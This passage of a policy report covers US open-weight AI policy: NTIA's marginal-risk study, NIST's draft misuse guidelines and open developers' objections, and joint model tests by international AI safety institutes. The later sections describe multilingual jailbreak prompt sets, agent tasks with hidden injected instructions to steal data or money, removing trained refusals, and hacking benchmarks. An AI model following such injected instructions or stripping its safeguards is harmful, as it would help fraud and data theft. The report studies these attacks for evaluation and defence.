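NTIA received 332 comments, most of which accepted marginal risk as the right approach, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. Under the report's test, a risk counted as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, other technologies and smaller AI models. For any policy that would restrict weights, the risk also had to exceed that from models already in circulation.

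NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than public information on the internet. It also noted that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Future models might be different, especially if they were trained on confidential biological data or became better at reasoning through many steps. In 2025, companies' own tests cast doubt on NTIA's finding.

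The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. Attackers may have used Meta's Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details, and NTIA thought that phishing and other ways of tricking people might be the largest near-term risk. But hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and open models might only continue the trend.

NTIA set the study's cut-off at 10 billion weights, based on the order's "tens of billions". This largely excluded the clearest harm, sexual abuse imagery, which people make with open models well below that size. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of weights. Size was also becoming a poor guide to ability. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests.

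NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have slowed safety research and made it harder to collect the missing evidence. It might also have pushed investment abroad, and it would have done little about models from countries without a similar ban. Some commenters thought the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech.

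### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA recommended a three-stage plan. The government would first collect evidence by testing models, funding research and, where appropriate, compelling audits. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, officials would consider acting.

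The decision to monitor depended heavily on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. Tests of closed models would give the government early warning, and the runway was the time it would have to respond.

An appendix illustrated the thresholds with the example of a model that helps someone make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person still needs and how hard the materials are to buy. The table below shows what they might then restrict. In the table, "fine-tuning" means security controls on customising closed models with sensitive data.

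| Where the materials are sold | Doctorate needed | Master's needed | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist supplier, heavily regulated | Nothing | Nothing | Models | Models |
| Specialist supplier, lightly regulated | Nothing | Models or materials | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Materials | Models or materials | Any of the three | Any of the three |
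| Local shop or internet search | Materials or fine-tuning | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three |

NTIA offered this as an example of how decisions might work, not as a set of real thresholds. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

The government could respond in several ways that do not require a responsible developer. It could control dangerous materials, improve email filters against phishing, or order hosting platforms not to carry certain weights. These measures would work as well against misuse of the 30B model as against misuse of a company's model. Orders to platforms are the weakest option, because the French company Mistral had already published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. NTIA accepted that restrictions on weights would depend heavily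 on other countries adopting similar ones.

### A baseline that rises

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness. The idea has serious critics, who mainly object that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing new models only with existing ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" and warns that it could let total risk grow exponentially.

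If each new model increases the yearly harm from some kind of misuse by 5%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the harm is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can hide how capable they have all become. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. By that comparison, releasing it added almost no risk. Yet the best models on the test, which did not measure uplift, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

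Defenders of the marginal-risk test can reply that it measures what a decision can change. If ten equally capable models are already online, withholding the eleventh prevents very little. The 5% example also exaggerates the problem if new models only duplicate old ones, because the harm then stops growing. NTIA also said that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

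This is a good answer for a maintainer deciding about one release, but a weaker one for a government making a rule for all of them, since the rule influences how many models there will be and how capable they become. One remedy is to keep the original baseline, such as what people could do with web search alone, and limit the total increase above it. In the example, a limit of 20% would stop the fourth release, because four increases of 5% compound to about 22% (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). NTIA's sample grid is similar because it is based on how much skill a weapon-maker still needs, not how much the latest model has changed that.

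*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead ties the amount of testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with the most intensive checks for open models that surpass it. That would spare most volunteer projects heavy testing, but it sets no limit on total risk, because the frontier keeps moving. The framework also recommends that developers test again after any material change to training or to a model's tools. It finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same criticism.

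A limit on total risk works only if someone tracks the total. The 30B model's volunteers cannot know what other groups will publish next month, and no project has much reason to restrict its own releases for the sake of the others. A government monitoring programme could have tracked the total.

### Harms too rare to count

Because fraud happens every day, researchers can in principle count cases before and after a model's release. Counting would be of little use for an engineered pandemic, because it might happen only once, and the harm would already be done. NTIA recognized that studies of published models provide little information about future ones, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released.

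*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a partial answer to how marginal risk can be measured. It divides a possible attack into stages and uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk at each stage if the attacker has no AI. It then repeats the estimates for an attacker with AI. The marginal risk is the difference between the two.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of learning the technique, a 10% chance of then making the weapon and a 5% chance of then using it successfully. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. If a model doubles the first figure, the overall chance becomes 2 in 1,000, so the marginal risk is 1 in 1,000 per attempt. But if the experts' three estimates are all too high or all too low by a factor of three, the result is off by a factor of 27. The method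 is better for showing where people disagree than for producing a reliable estimate.

Without enough data, the decision therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. NTIA placed it on those who wanted restrictions, which it thought should require significant evidence. In case it was wrong, NTIA relied on early warning from closed models, which required someone in government to keep monitoring them.

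### After the order was revoked

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This immediately halted the requirement for companies to share safety test results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), and removed one of the best sources of early warning. In a second order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance.

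Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the repealed order's work was complete, since its reports were written and anyone could build on them. NTIA's study was indeed finished, but its recommendation called for years of further work. Americans for Responsible Innovation explained at the time that, after a repeal, career staff would normally expect to stop new work until the incoming administration reaffirmed it.

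AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the administration's July 2025 strategy, leaves the decision to release a model to its developer and calls for a "supportive environment" for open models. It gives NTIA a different job, helping to persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

A further order in June 2026 revived some of the 2023 tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it relies on voluntary oversight. It does not require licensing or compel companies to share information about their latest models.

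The US centre has taken over part of the monitoring, though there is no sign of a formal handover. It tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and has since examined a successor, Kimi K3, jointly with its British counterpart. These tests supply some of the evidence NTIA wanted, at least while the centre publishes the results. The rest of the plan seems to be missing, namely thresholds fixed in advance and a list of what the government would do if a model crossed one.

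In April 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. That gap is roughly the time policymakers have to act before open models catch up with a new frontier capability. Biden's order had given NTIA almost nine months just to write its report.

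## The NIST misuse guidelines and the objections of open developers, 2024 to 2026

Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to write guidelines for developers of dangerous models. The US centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, drafted them. The first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out in July 2024, the same month as NTIA's study. An expanded second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed on 15 January 2025. Both are drafts of NIST AI 800-1.

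The guidelines are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for a model's "initial developer". They use the order's definition of a dual-use model, which the 30B model could meet. NIST sets seven objectives and, for each, suggests practices and the records that would show whether an organisation had followed them. An organisation may choose other practices if it can explain why they work at least as well. Volunteers would need to do this, because they cannot follow several of the practices as written.

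### Seven objectives for a project with no single developer

The first objective is to identify potential misuse before training begins. NIST suggests starting with "proxy models", existing models that probably have similar abilities. The 30B model's volunteers would look at how people have misused open models of about that size. They would then write threat profiles, each naming a likely attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. For bank fraud, the tasks might be to obtain customers' phone numbers, write convincing messages, talk victims into making a transfer, and move the money before the bank notices. A language model helps a great deal with the second and third tasks and much less with the others. The volunteers would also estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, compared with what attackers can already do. A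 distributed project can meet this objective in full because the work requires research and discussion but no central authority.

Planning how to manage the risk is harder, because the plan has to be binding. NIST wants an organisation to match each dangerous ability to a safeguard, decide how much risk it will tolerate, and settle in advance what it will do if the safeguards are too weak. The volunteers could agree, for example, that nobody will publish the model if it beats a particular existing model on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. But NIST notes that an organisation's tolerance for risk may reflect its legal duties, and these volunteers live under 25 legal systems. The group also cannot stop a maintainer who has the upload password from changing their mind and publishing the model. It can meet this second objective in part. It would do best to agree on the rule before training,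 when nobody has a finished model they are eager to publish.

The third objective is to protect the model from unauthorised access, "if necessary". For open weights, this matters only until release, because an earlier leak would take the decision whether to release away from the project. NIST recommends limiting who can reach the weights, or using controls that require two people to act together. If the 30B model were trained on one supercomputer, the project could probably do this with the operators' help. In a DiLoCo run it could not, because every site holds a complete copy. A donor who leaked the weights would be an insider using access that the project had granted.

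NIST advises that if a model relies on secrecy, developers should build it only when the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that changes. A project that trains over the internet should therefore train only models it would be willing to publish. The rest of this objective assumes central control.

Measuring the risk, the fourth objective, suits volunteers better. NIST recommends cheap automated tests first, then more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It says testers should try to get the best performance out of the model, by fine-tuning it if necessary. They should also assemble a red team, a group that tries to get past the safeguards as an attacker would, and give it at least as much information as a real attacker would have. For an open model, that means the weights and everything else the project publishes. Volunteers can do much of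 this, and outsiders can repeat it after release. But the project can meet the objective only in part, because volunteers would struggle to run laboratory experiments and to find expertise on weapons, which NIST accepts is scarce and sometimes closely guarded.

NIST suggests that organisations with limited resources can estimate a model's risk by comparing it with a model that has already been studied. Suppose laboratory studies have shown that model A gives people significant help with making a virus. If model B does much worse than A on written questions about laboratory work, B's developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. This reasoning is weak, since B could be much less capable than A and still be dangerous. The comparison would be more reassuring if the studies had found that A gave little help.

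The fifth objective is to reduce the risk before release, and to change or delay the release if the risk remains too high. The volunteers can remove dangerous material from the training text, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and try methods that make the refusals harder to remove. NIST also suggests offering a model through a controlled service before publishing its weights. The project would then need something very like a company to run the service, pay for it and deal with complaints.

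NIST also recommends a margin of safety to allow for what the tests missed and what attackers learn after release. An open project needs a wider margin than a company, which can tighten its filters as attackers improve, because the project has to allow in advance for everything people might learn to do with its model while copies exist. An open project can partly meet the fifth objective if its maintainers are willing not to publish.

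The sixth objective, monitoring and responding to misuse, fits worst. NIST recommends automated systems to detect misuse and a plan for responding to it. Its examples of safeguards include restricting users who misuse the model, returning to an earlier version, and withdrawing the model. The 30B project could neither monitor downloaded copies nor apply any of these safeguards to them. For published weights, NIST suggests more modest steps, such as keeping a channel for reports of misuse and working with hosting platforms against versions made for harmful purposes. Volunteers could do both if enough of them were still interested a year after release.

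Two other practices under this objective depend on having a legal entity. One is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith. BigScience was structured informally, with no organisation to make the promise, so each contributor with rights in the model would have to make it separately. The other is a bounty for people who find flaws, which requires money, and BigScience could not pay even its own contributors. The sixth objective mostly depends on central control.

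The last objective is to disclose how the developer manages misuse risk. An open project already publishes much of what NIST wants, such as its test methods, its data sources and its rules for filtering that data. It can add instructions for people who build on the model. Volunteers can meet this objective in full, and probably more easily than a company with trade secrets. They will find it harder to withhold sensitive details. NIST advises care over sharing detailed weapons scenarios or newly discovered routes to harm, but a project that debates everything in shared documents has few places to keep such information private.

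### What open developers wanted changed

NIST received comments on the first draft from more than 70 experts. Trade associations have staff to answer such consultations, but a project like BigScience does not. *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), for instance, came from SIIA, a trade association that represents nearly 400 companies in the information business. Mozilla's comments raised the concerns of projects like BigScience most directly. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has worked with volunteers around the world since 1998. It also has a commercial interest, as it has committed $30 million to its own AI company and $35 million to responsible technology start-ups.

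Mozilla's main objection was that the draft assumed a developer was "a single entity, or at least a set of entities under common control". People often copy open models, split off new projects with different aims and licences, and add components that the original makers never see. Mozilla argued that one set of duties could not sensibly apply to everyone involved. It asked NIST for a responsibility model, with wording in each practice to show who it applied to.

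The seven objectives support this. The 30B model's contributors can filter training text, but only a hosting platform can remove a page. The guidelines would be clearer if they named who should carry out each practice. Even then, a responsibility model can assign a duty to the stranger who fine-tunes the 30B model, but a stranger who intends to rob pensioners will ignore it.

The second complaint was about the burden of following the practices, which Mozilla thought was disproportionate for everyone except a handful of very large companies. Mozilla proposed tiers based on a project's size or impact. It admitted that lighter rules for some projects might add risk, but thought guidance that small projects could follow would do more good than guidance they ignored. The 30B project belongs near the bottom by size, since it has no staff and no budget, but it could belong near the top by impact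 if a million people downloaded the model. Tiers based on what a model can do would handle this better, though a project would have to run some tests to find out which tier it was in.

Mozilla also argued that openness and risk management need not conflict. It proposed "gradients of access", a series of steps that give users progressively more control over a model, with the risks of each step described alongside it. Its examples were using a chat interface, training the model, viewing the weights directly, and downloading the model locally.

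For the 30B model, the first step might be chat access, where people have to get past any filters and trained refusals. The second might be fine-tuning on the project's server. People may be able to train the refusals away, but the operator can inspect their training examples and close their accounts. The last step is downloading the model, after which the operator can't see how people use it. The large increase in risk comes at this last step, and a distributed project that publishes its weights goes straight to it. Gradients would therefore help a project that is still deciding how to release its model more than one that has already chosen open weights.

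Mozilla based part of its argument on ordinary software, where many people can inspect open code, find flaws and repair them. It wanted NIST to draw on decades of research into managing such risks. The comparison works well for accidental flaws, because users generally want the repaired version, but less well for misuse. If volunteers improve the 30B model's refusals, a fraudster can keep using the old copy. Openness still helps outsiders discover that a model is dangerous, which is useful to anyone who might defend against it.

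Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) both pointed out that models are increasingly used together. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, worried about misuse spreading through networks of AI systems. Mozilla asked whether four models with 4 billion weights each, running together, would count as one dual-use model. Together they have 16 billion weights, which might count as "tens of billions", but each could come from a different group of developers who didn't know that somebody would combine them.

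Near the end of its general comments, Mozilla made the request closest to the situation of the 30B model, asking NIST to consider guidance on managing misuse in "global, collaborative open source AI development". It also wanted NIST to work with other standards organisations and AI safety institutes so that their approaches would be consistent. Mozilla conceded that this might not belong in the current document.

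### What NIST changed in the second draft

In its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST said it had tried to make the guidelines more useful to open developers, with practices in proportion to the risk, and to cover more of the people who handle a model after its developer. Its other main changes were more emphasis on marginal risk and new appendices on testing, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattack.

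The table compares specific requests with the January 2025 text. One is from the think tank IAPS, whose *Response to the RFC* asked for the objectives to follow a model's life cycle from before training until after an incident.

| Request | Second draft | Did NIST meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla: a responsibility model | Describes the roles of eight groups and points most of them to relevant objectives | Partly |
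| Mozilla: gradients of access | Tells testers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, but has no ladder of steps and risks | Partly |
| Mozilla: tiers by size or impact | Allows practices to vary with a developer's size and resources, but sets no tiers | Only slightly |
| Mozilla: name open-source repositories as a way of distributing models | Names them in the glossary | Yes |
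| Mozilla: define "open-source" models | Has no such definition in the glossary | No |
| Mozilla: clarify which models count as dual-use | Keeps the definition from Biden's order | No |
| Center for Data Innovation: a way to report incidents | Tells developers to collect verified reports in a standard format and share them | Mostly |
| IAPS: follow the model's life cycle | Keeps seven objectives and matches them to stages in a diagram | Partly |
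| Mozilla: guidance on global, collaborative development | Has none in the main text | No |

Mozilla had also criticised the definition of jailbreaking, which NIST dealt with by leaving the word out of the glossary.

Some open developers were disappointed, but the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

NIST's eight groups are:

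1. companies that supply computing power
2. platforms that host models
3. people who adapt models or build applications with them
4. app stores and other distribution platforms
5. outside evaluators and auditors
6. academics and independent researchers
7. government agencies
8. users and the public

This improves the guidance for the later part of a model's life. The guidelines now cover the stranger who fine-tunes the 30B model, with advice to start from the information that the original developer shared and, if necessary, to go through all seven objectives. They also give hosting platforms a role in setting terms of service, watching for misuse and reporting it. NIST gives suppliers of computing power a smaller role. It asks them to help protect the weights but does not mention that they can refuse or stop a training run.

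Under the NIST guidelines, the 30B model's 200 contributors still count as a single "initial developer". NIST divided up the work that follows the developer's, but not the work inside a project where one person chooses the data, another lends the processors and a third uploads the file. Such a project has to divide that work itself. The simplest way would be to name someone responsible for each practice, which would also reveal any practice that nobody had agreed to do.

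The changes on marginal risk are clearer. NIST states that the guidelines apply to the "additional or novel" misuse risk that a model introduces, and that assessors should compare the model with tools attackers already have, including existing models, and account for barriers such as limits on access to materials. This helps a volunteer project, because a new model that closely resembles a dozen others probably adds little risk. It also opens the guidelines to the criticism that the baseline rises with each release, and NIST did not set a limit on total risk.

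### Advice on chemical and biological weapons

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse shows how much work a full assessment takes. NIST suggests three kinds of attacker outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Assessors then ask which barriers a model could remove. These include technical barriers, such as not knowing why an experiment keeps failing, and operational ones, such as having to buy equipment from suppliers who check their customers. NIST also counts motivation as a barrier, because a would-be attacker may give up on something that looks too difficult, and a chatbot that keeps answering questions can make it look manageable.

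NIST recommends choosing which scenarios to study first by considering how severe the harm would be, how much the model would change the attacker's prospects, and how likely it is to overcome the barriers. A trained virologist with a good laboratory may gain little from a model because they could probably succeed without it. An amateur could gain more knowledge from it but still fail for lack of equipment. The same model can therefore add different amounts of risk for different attackers, and a single biology test score will not measure those differences.

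NIST does not expect most small projects to do the full exercise. It considers detailed threat profiles necessary mainly when a model may give attackers abilities they can't already get. In other cases, a developer can usually rely on simpler methods, such as comparing the model with existing ones. The 30B model's volunteers could probably use these simpler methods unless the model turned out to be unexpectedly good at biology.

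NIST expects developers to work closely with the American government, which knows more about likely attackers and past incidents and can supply threat profiles. A company in California can arrange a confidential meeting with officials. It is much less clear whom a project with volunteers in 25 countries would send, or whether officials would tell that person anything sensitive. The volunteers might approach the institutes in their own countries, but NIST does not explain how a project should combine advice from several governments or what to do if they disagree.

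The main text is only slightly more international. NIST suggests that developers consider aligning their transparency reports with commitments such as the G7's code of conduct and those from the Seoul summit. It also recommends applicable international standards for computer security. These references might help a company report the same work in several markets, but they do not help a distributed project decide who should do the work.

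### A draft that never became final

NIST published the second draft five days before President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The consultation continued, and when NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, it kept the deadline of 15 March. A day before the deadline, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, submitted its response, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which drew partly on the institute's earlier work on malicious use and open models.

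The guidelines seem to have gone no further than the second draft. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the US centre's publications and news still included that draft but no final version, and NIST does not appear to have said publicly that it had completed or withdrawn the document. The revocation of the order is an obvious but incomplete explanation, because NIST had also based the guidelines on the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 presidential memorandum. The centre's change of name and mandate in June 2025 may have mattered as much.

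The centre meanwhile continued the AI 800 series. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about automated testing of language models. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of test results, and AI 800-4 covers current practices and challenges after a model's deployment. These later documents focus on measuring or observing AI systems, while AI 800-1 also covers how a developer should decide whether to release a model and who else should help prevent misuse.

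A distributed project can still follow the second draft, which is free and was never legally binding. But outsiders, such as a hospital choosing a model or a hosting platform deciding what to require, have less reason to rely on an unfinished draft from January 2025 that nobody appears to be maintaining. The project's volunteers would also have to check which parts had gone out of date, especially the advice on testing.

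### A new draft on measuring uplift

The centre returned to part of the subject on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" means AI, and uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. For misuse, the task is either harmful or a safe substitute for a harmful one.

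The usual way to measure uplift is an experiment in which one group of people uses the model and a control group does not. In the second draft of AI 800-1, NIST described three versions, in which participants do computer or web-based tasks, plan a whole attack on paper, or carry out physical work in a laboratory. NIST recommended choosing participants with the same level of expertise as the attackers in question, testing their skills instead of asking them to rate themselves, giving them time to learn to use the model, and preventing the groups from sharing information. It also advised looking at the best performers as well as the average, because a model that helps only a few people a great deal could still be dangerous.

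These experiments give better evidence than written tests but are hard to do well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies. The remedies they document include standard libraries of tasks, which would make studies easier to compare.

The number of participants is a problem for any developer, and a particularly awkward one for marginal risk. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the control group succeeds, and a fraction *q* of those with the model. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

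*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)².

The figure 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

Suppose 20% of novices complete a laboratory task using web search, and 30% complete it with the 30B model. Detecting that difference takes about 290 people in each group. If 28% could already complete it with another open model, the 30B model adds only two percentage points, and detecting that difference would take about 8,000 people in each group. No volunteer project could pay for such a study, and it is hard to imagine a government paying for one for each new release.

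An uplift study is therefore much better at detecting a model's large advantage over web search than a small one over the previous model. This is another reason to keep web search as the baseline.

The same kind of experiment works for open and closed models. Once the 30B model's weights were public, an institute or university could run a study without the project's cooperation, and the volunteers would not need their own laboratory. For an open model, though, participants should use a version with the refusals removed, because an attacker could easily make or download one. It is not yet clear whether the final version of SP 2400-801 will treat open models separately.

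Developers of open models have until 22 February to ask for it. NIST also received comments from abroad on the 2024 draft, including *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which Schuett, Williams and colleagues wrote for GovAI, a nonprofit in Oxford.

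## Safety institutes test models together, 2024 to 2026

Mozilla had wanted NIST to work with other countries' AI safety institutes so that their approaches would be consistent. Governments were already setting up a group for that kind of cooperation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November.

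The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the think tank CSIS, Italy and Germany were also potential members, but the last place went to Kenya. China is not a member, although it attended the first AI safety summit in Britain a year earlier (Silicon UK, *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*). TIME reported that on the opening day the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. The US centre has since tested DeepSeek's open weights, but no Chinese institute takes part in the Network's discussions of how to test models.

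The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research on risks, common practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting results, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. It sets no limit on acceptable risk and gives the Network no role in deciding whether anyone may release a model. Raimondo told the meeting, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people", but the *Mission Statement* doesn't specify how to identify such a model or who would stop its release.

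Members of the network agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Two assessors could meet all six conditions and still disagree about whether a risk was acceptable. In the most direct step against misuse, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, including ways to prevent sexual abuse imagery and fraud.

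### Why open models suit joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, all of which used open-weight models. Each institute can download the same model, run it on its own machines and test it again years later. With a closed model, every institute would need the company's cooperation, and the company could change the model between one institute's test and the next. The British and American institutes had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, but only because Anthropic gave them access.

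| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | One closed and one open for fraud and data leaks; two open for hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
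| Subject | Arithmetic, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |

Institutes testing the same model file can get different results, because one may quantise the model to fit its hardware, limit it to shorter answers or word the questions differently. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia repeated some of Singapore's tests on their own systems to see how much the computing environment affected the results, which would have been harder with a closed model.

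The institutes tested these models as released, with their trained refusals in place, so the results do not show what the models could do after a determined attacker modified them.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the three leading institutes ran three public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They knew two of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish good models, but their aim was to learn how to test together.

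To test school arithmetic, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore first reported a score of 89.9%, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Correcting the faults in Singapore's set-up raised its score to 96.2%.

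The second disagreement came from different prompting methods, not a mistake. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. If a government had ordered further checks on any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered them.

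The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* concludes that the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test. The American approach is better for testing misuse, because an attacker can also keep rewriting a prompt until it works.

The institutes ran the tests on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, partly to find out how to make such tools work together. The US institute also ran the general knowledge test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

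### Harmful requests in ten languages

Someone who wants to misuse a model can write to it in any language, so refusals that work only in English are a weak safeguard. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Network tested whether safeguards work in other languages. The institutes started with 699 English prompts: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, other crime and intellectual property violations. Staff translated the prompts or checked machine translations, producing over 6,000 prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

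Singapore ran the prompts through both models. Another language model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language did the same. Where they disagreed, the human judgement took precedence. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which.

Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model did about 14 percentage points worse in English than in its best other language.

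The automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In Japanese the disagreement was larger than the average gap between the two models, so an automatic score alone could have ranked them wrongly. The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, a model asked about a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted this response because of the warning, but the human reviewer did not.

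Translation could also change what a prompt tested. One prompt involved copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canadian reviewers noted that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer an attempt at misuse there. The exercise also had few reviewers for most languages, and the reported results come from a single run in each, so small differences between languages mean little.

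Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. The institutes ran 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark ten times each in English and Korean, for 800 attempts. They also gave the model 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, ten times each. After the confusion of the pilot, they agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which made the results quicker to review. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking either part of the exercise as evidence that a model was "unsafe or appropriate for release".

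The findings have reached developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, used them in a brief on attacks that switch or mix languages.

### Agents that commit fraud

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task. In the third exercise, nine institutes tested how agents handled fraud and private information. The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks, which the institutes translated from English into eight languages, including Hindi for the first time. The tools were simulated, so an agent that followed an instruction to empty a bank account could not move real money.

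Some tasks came from a malicious user, and an agent passed by refusing them outright. In others the user was honest, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest were honest requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Refusing an honest request counted as a failure.

The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open one passed 23%. These averages cover accidents and incompetence as well as misuse, and the French institute found such overall rates extremely difficult to interpret. The results for malicious users are more useful for judging misuse risk. In Hindi, the closed model refused 41% of malicious tasks and the open one refused 31%.

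An agent can also seem safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found that agents often completed a harmful task in English but got only partway in Farsi, because they could not use the translated tools. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. A government that recorded only the pass rate would think the agent was harmless and might not expect the next version to be more dangerous.

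Agents' work was harder to grade than ordinary conversation. Depending on the language, one automatic judge disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Sometimes an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had begun to help, while an automatic judge might pass it because the harm was incomplete.

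### How settings change a hacking score

The hacking part of the agent exercise most directly measured how testing methods affect results. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark, then changed one setting at a time.

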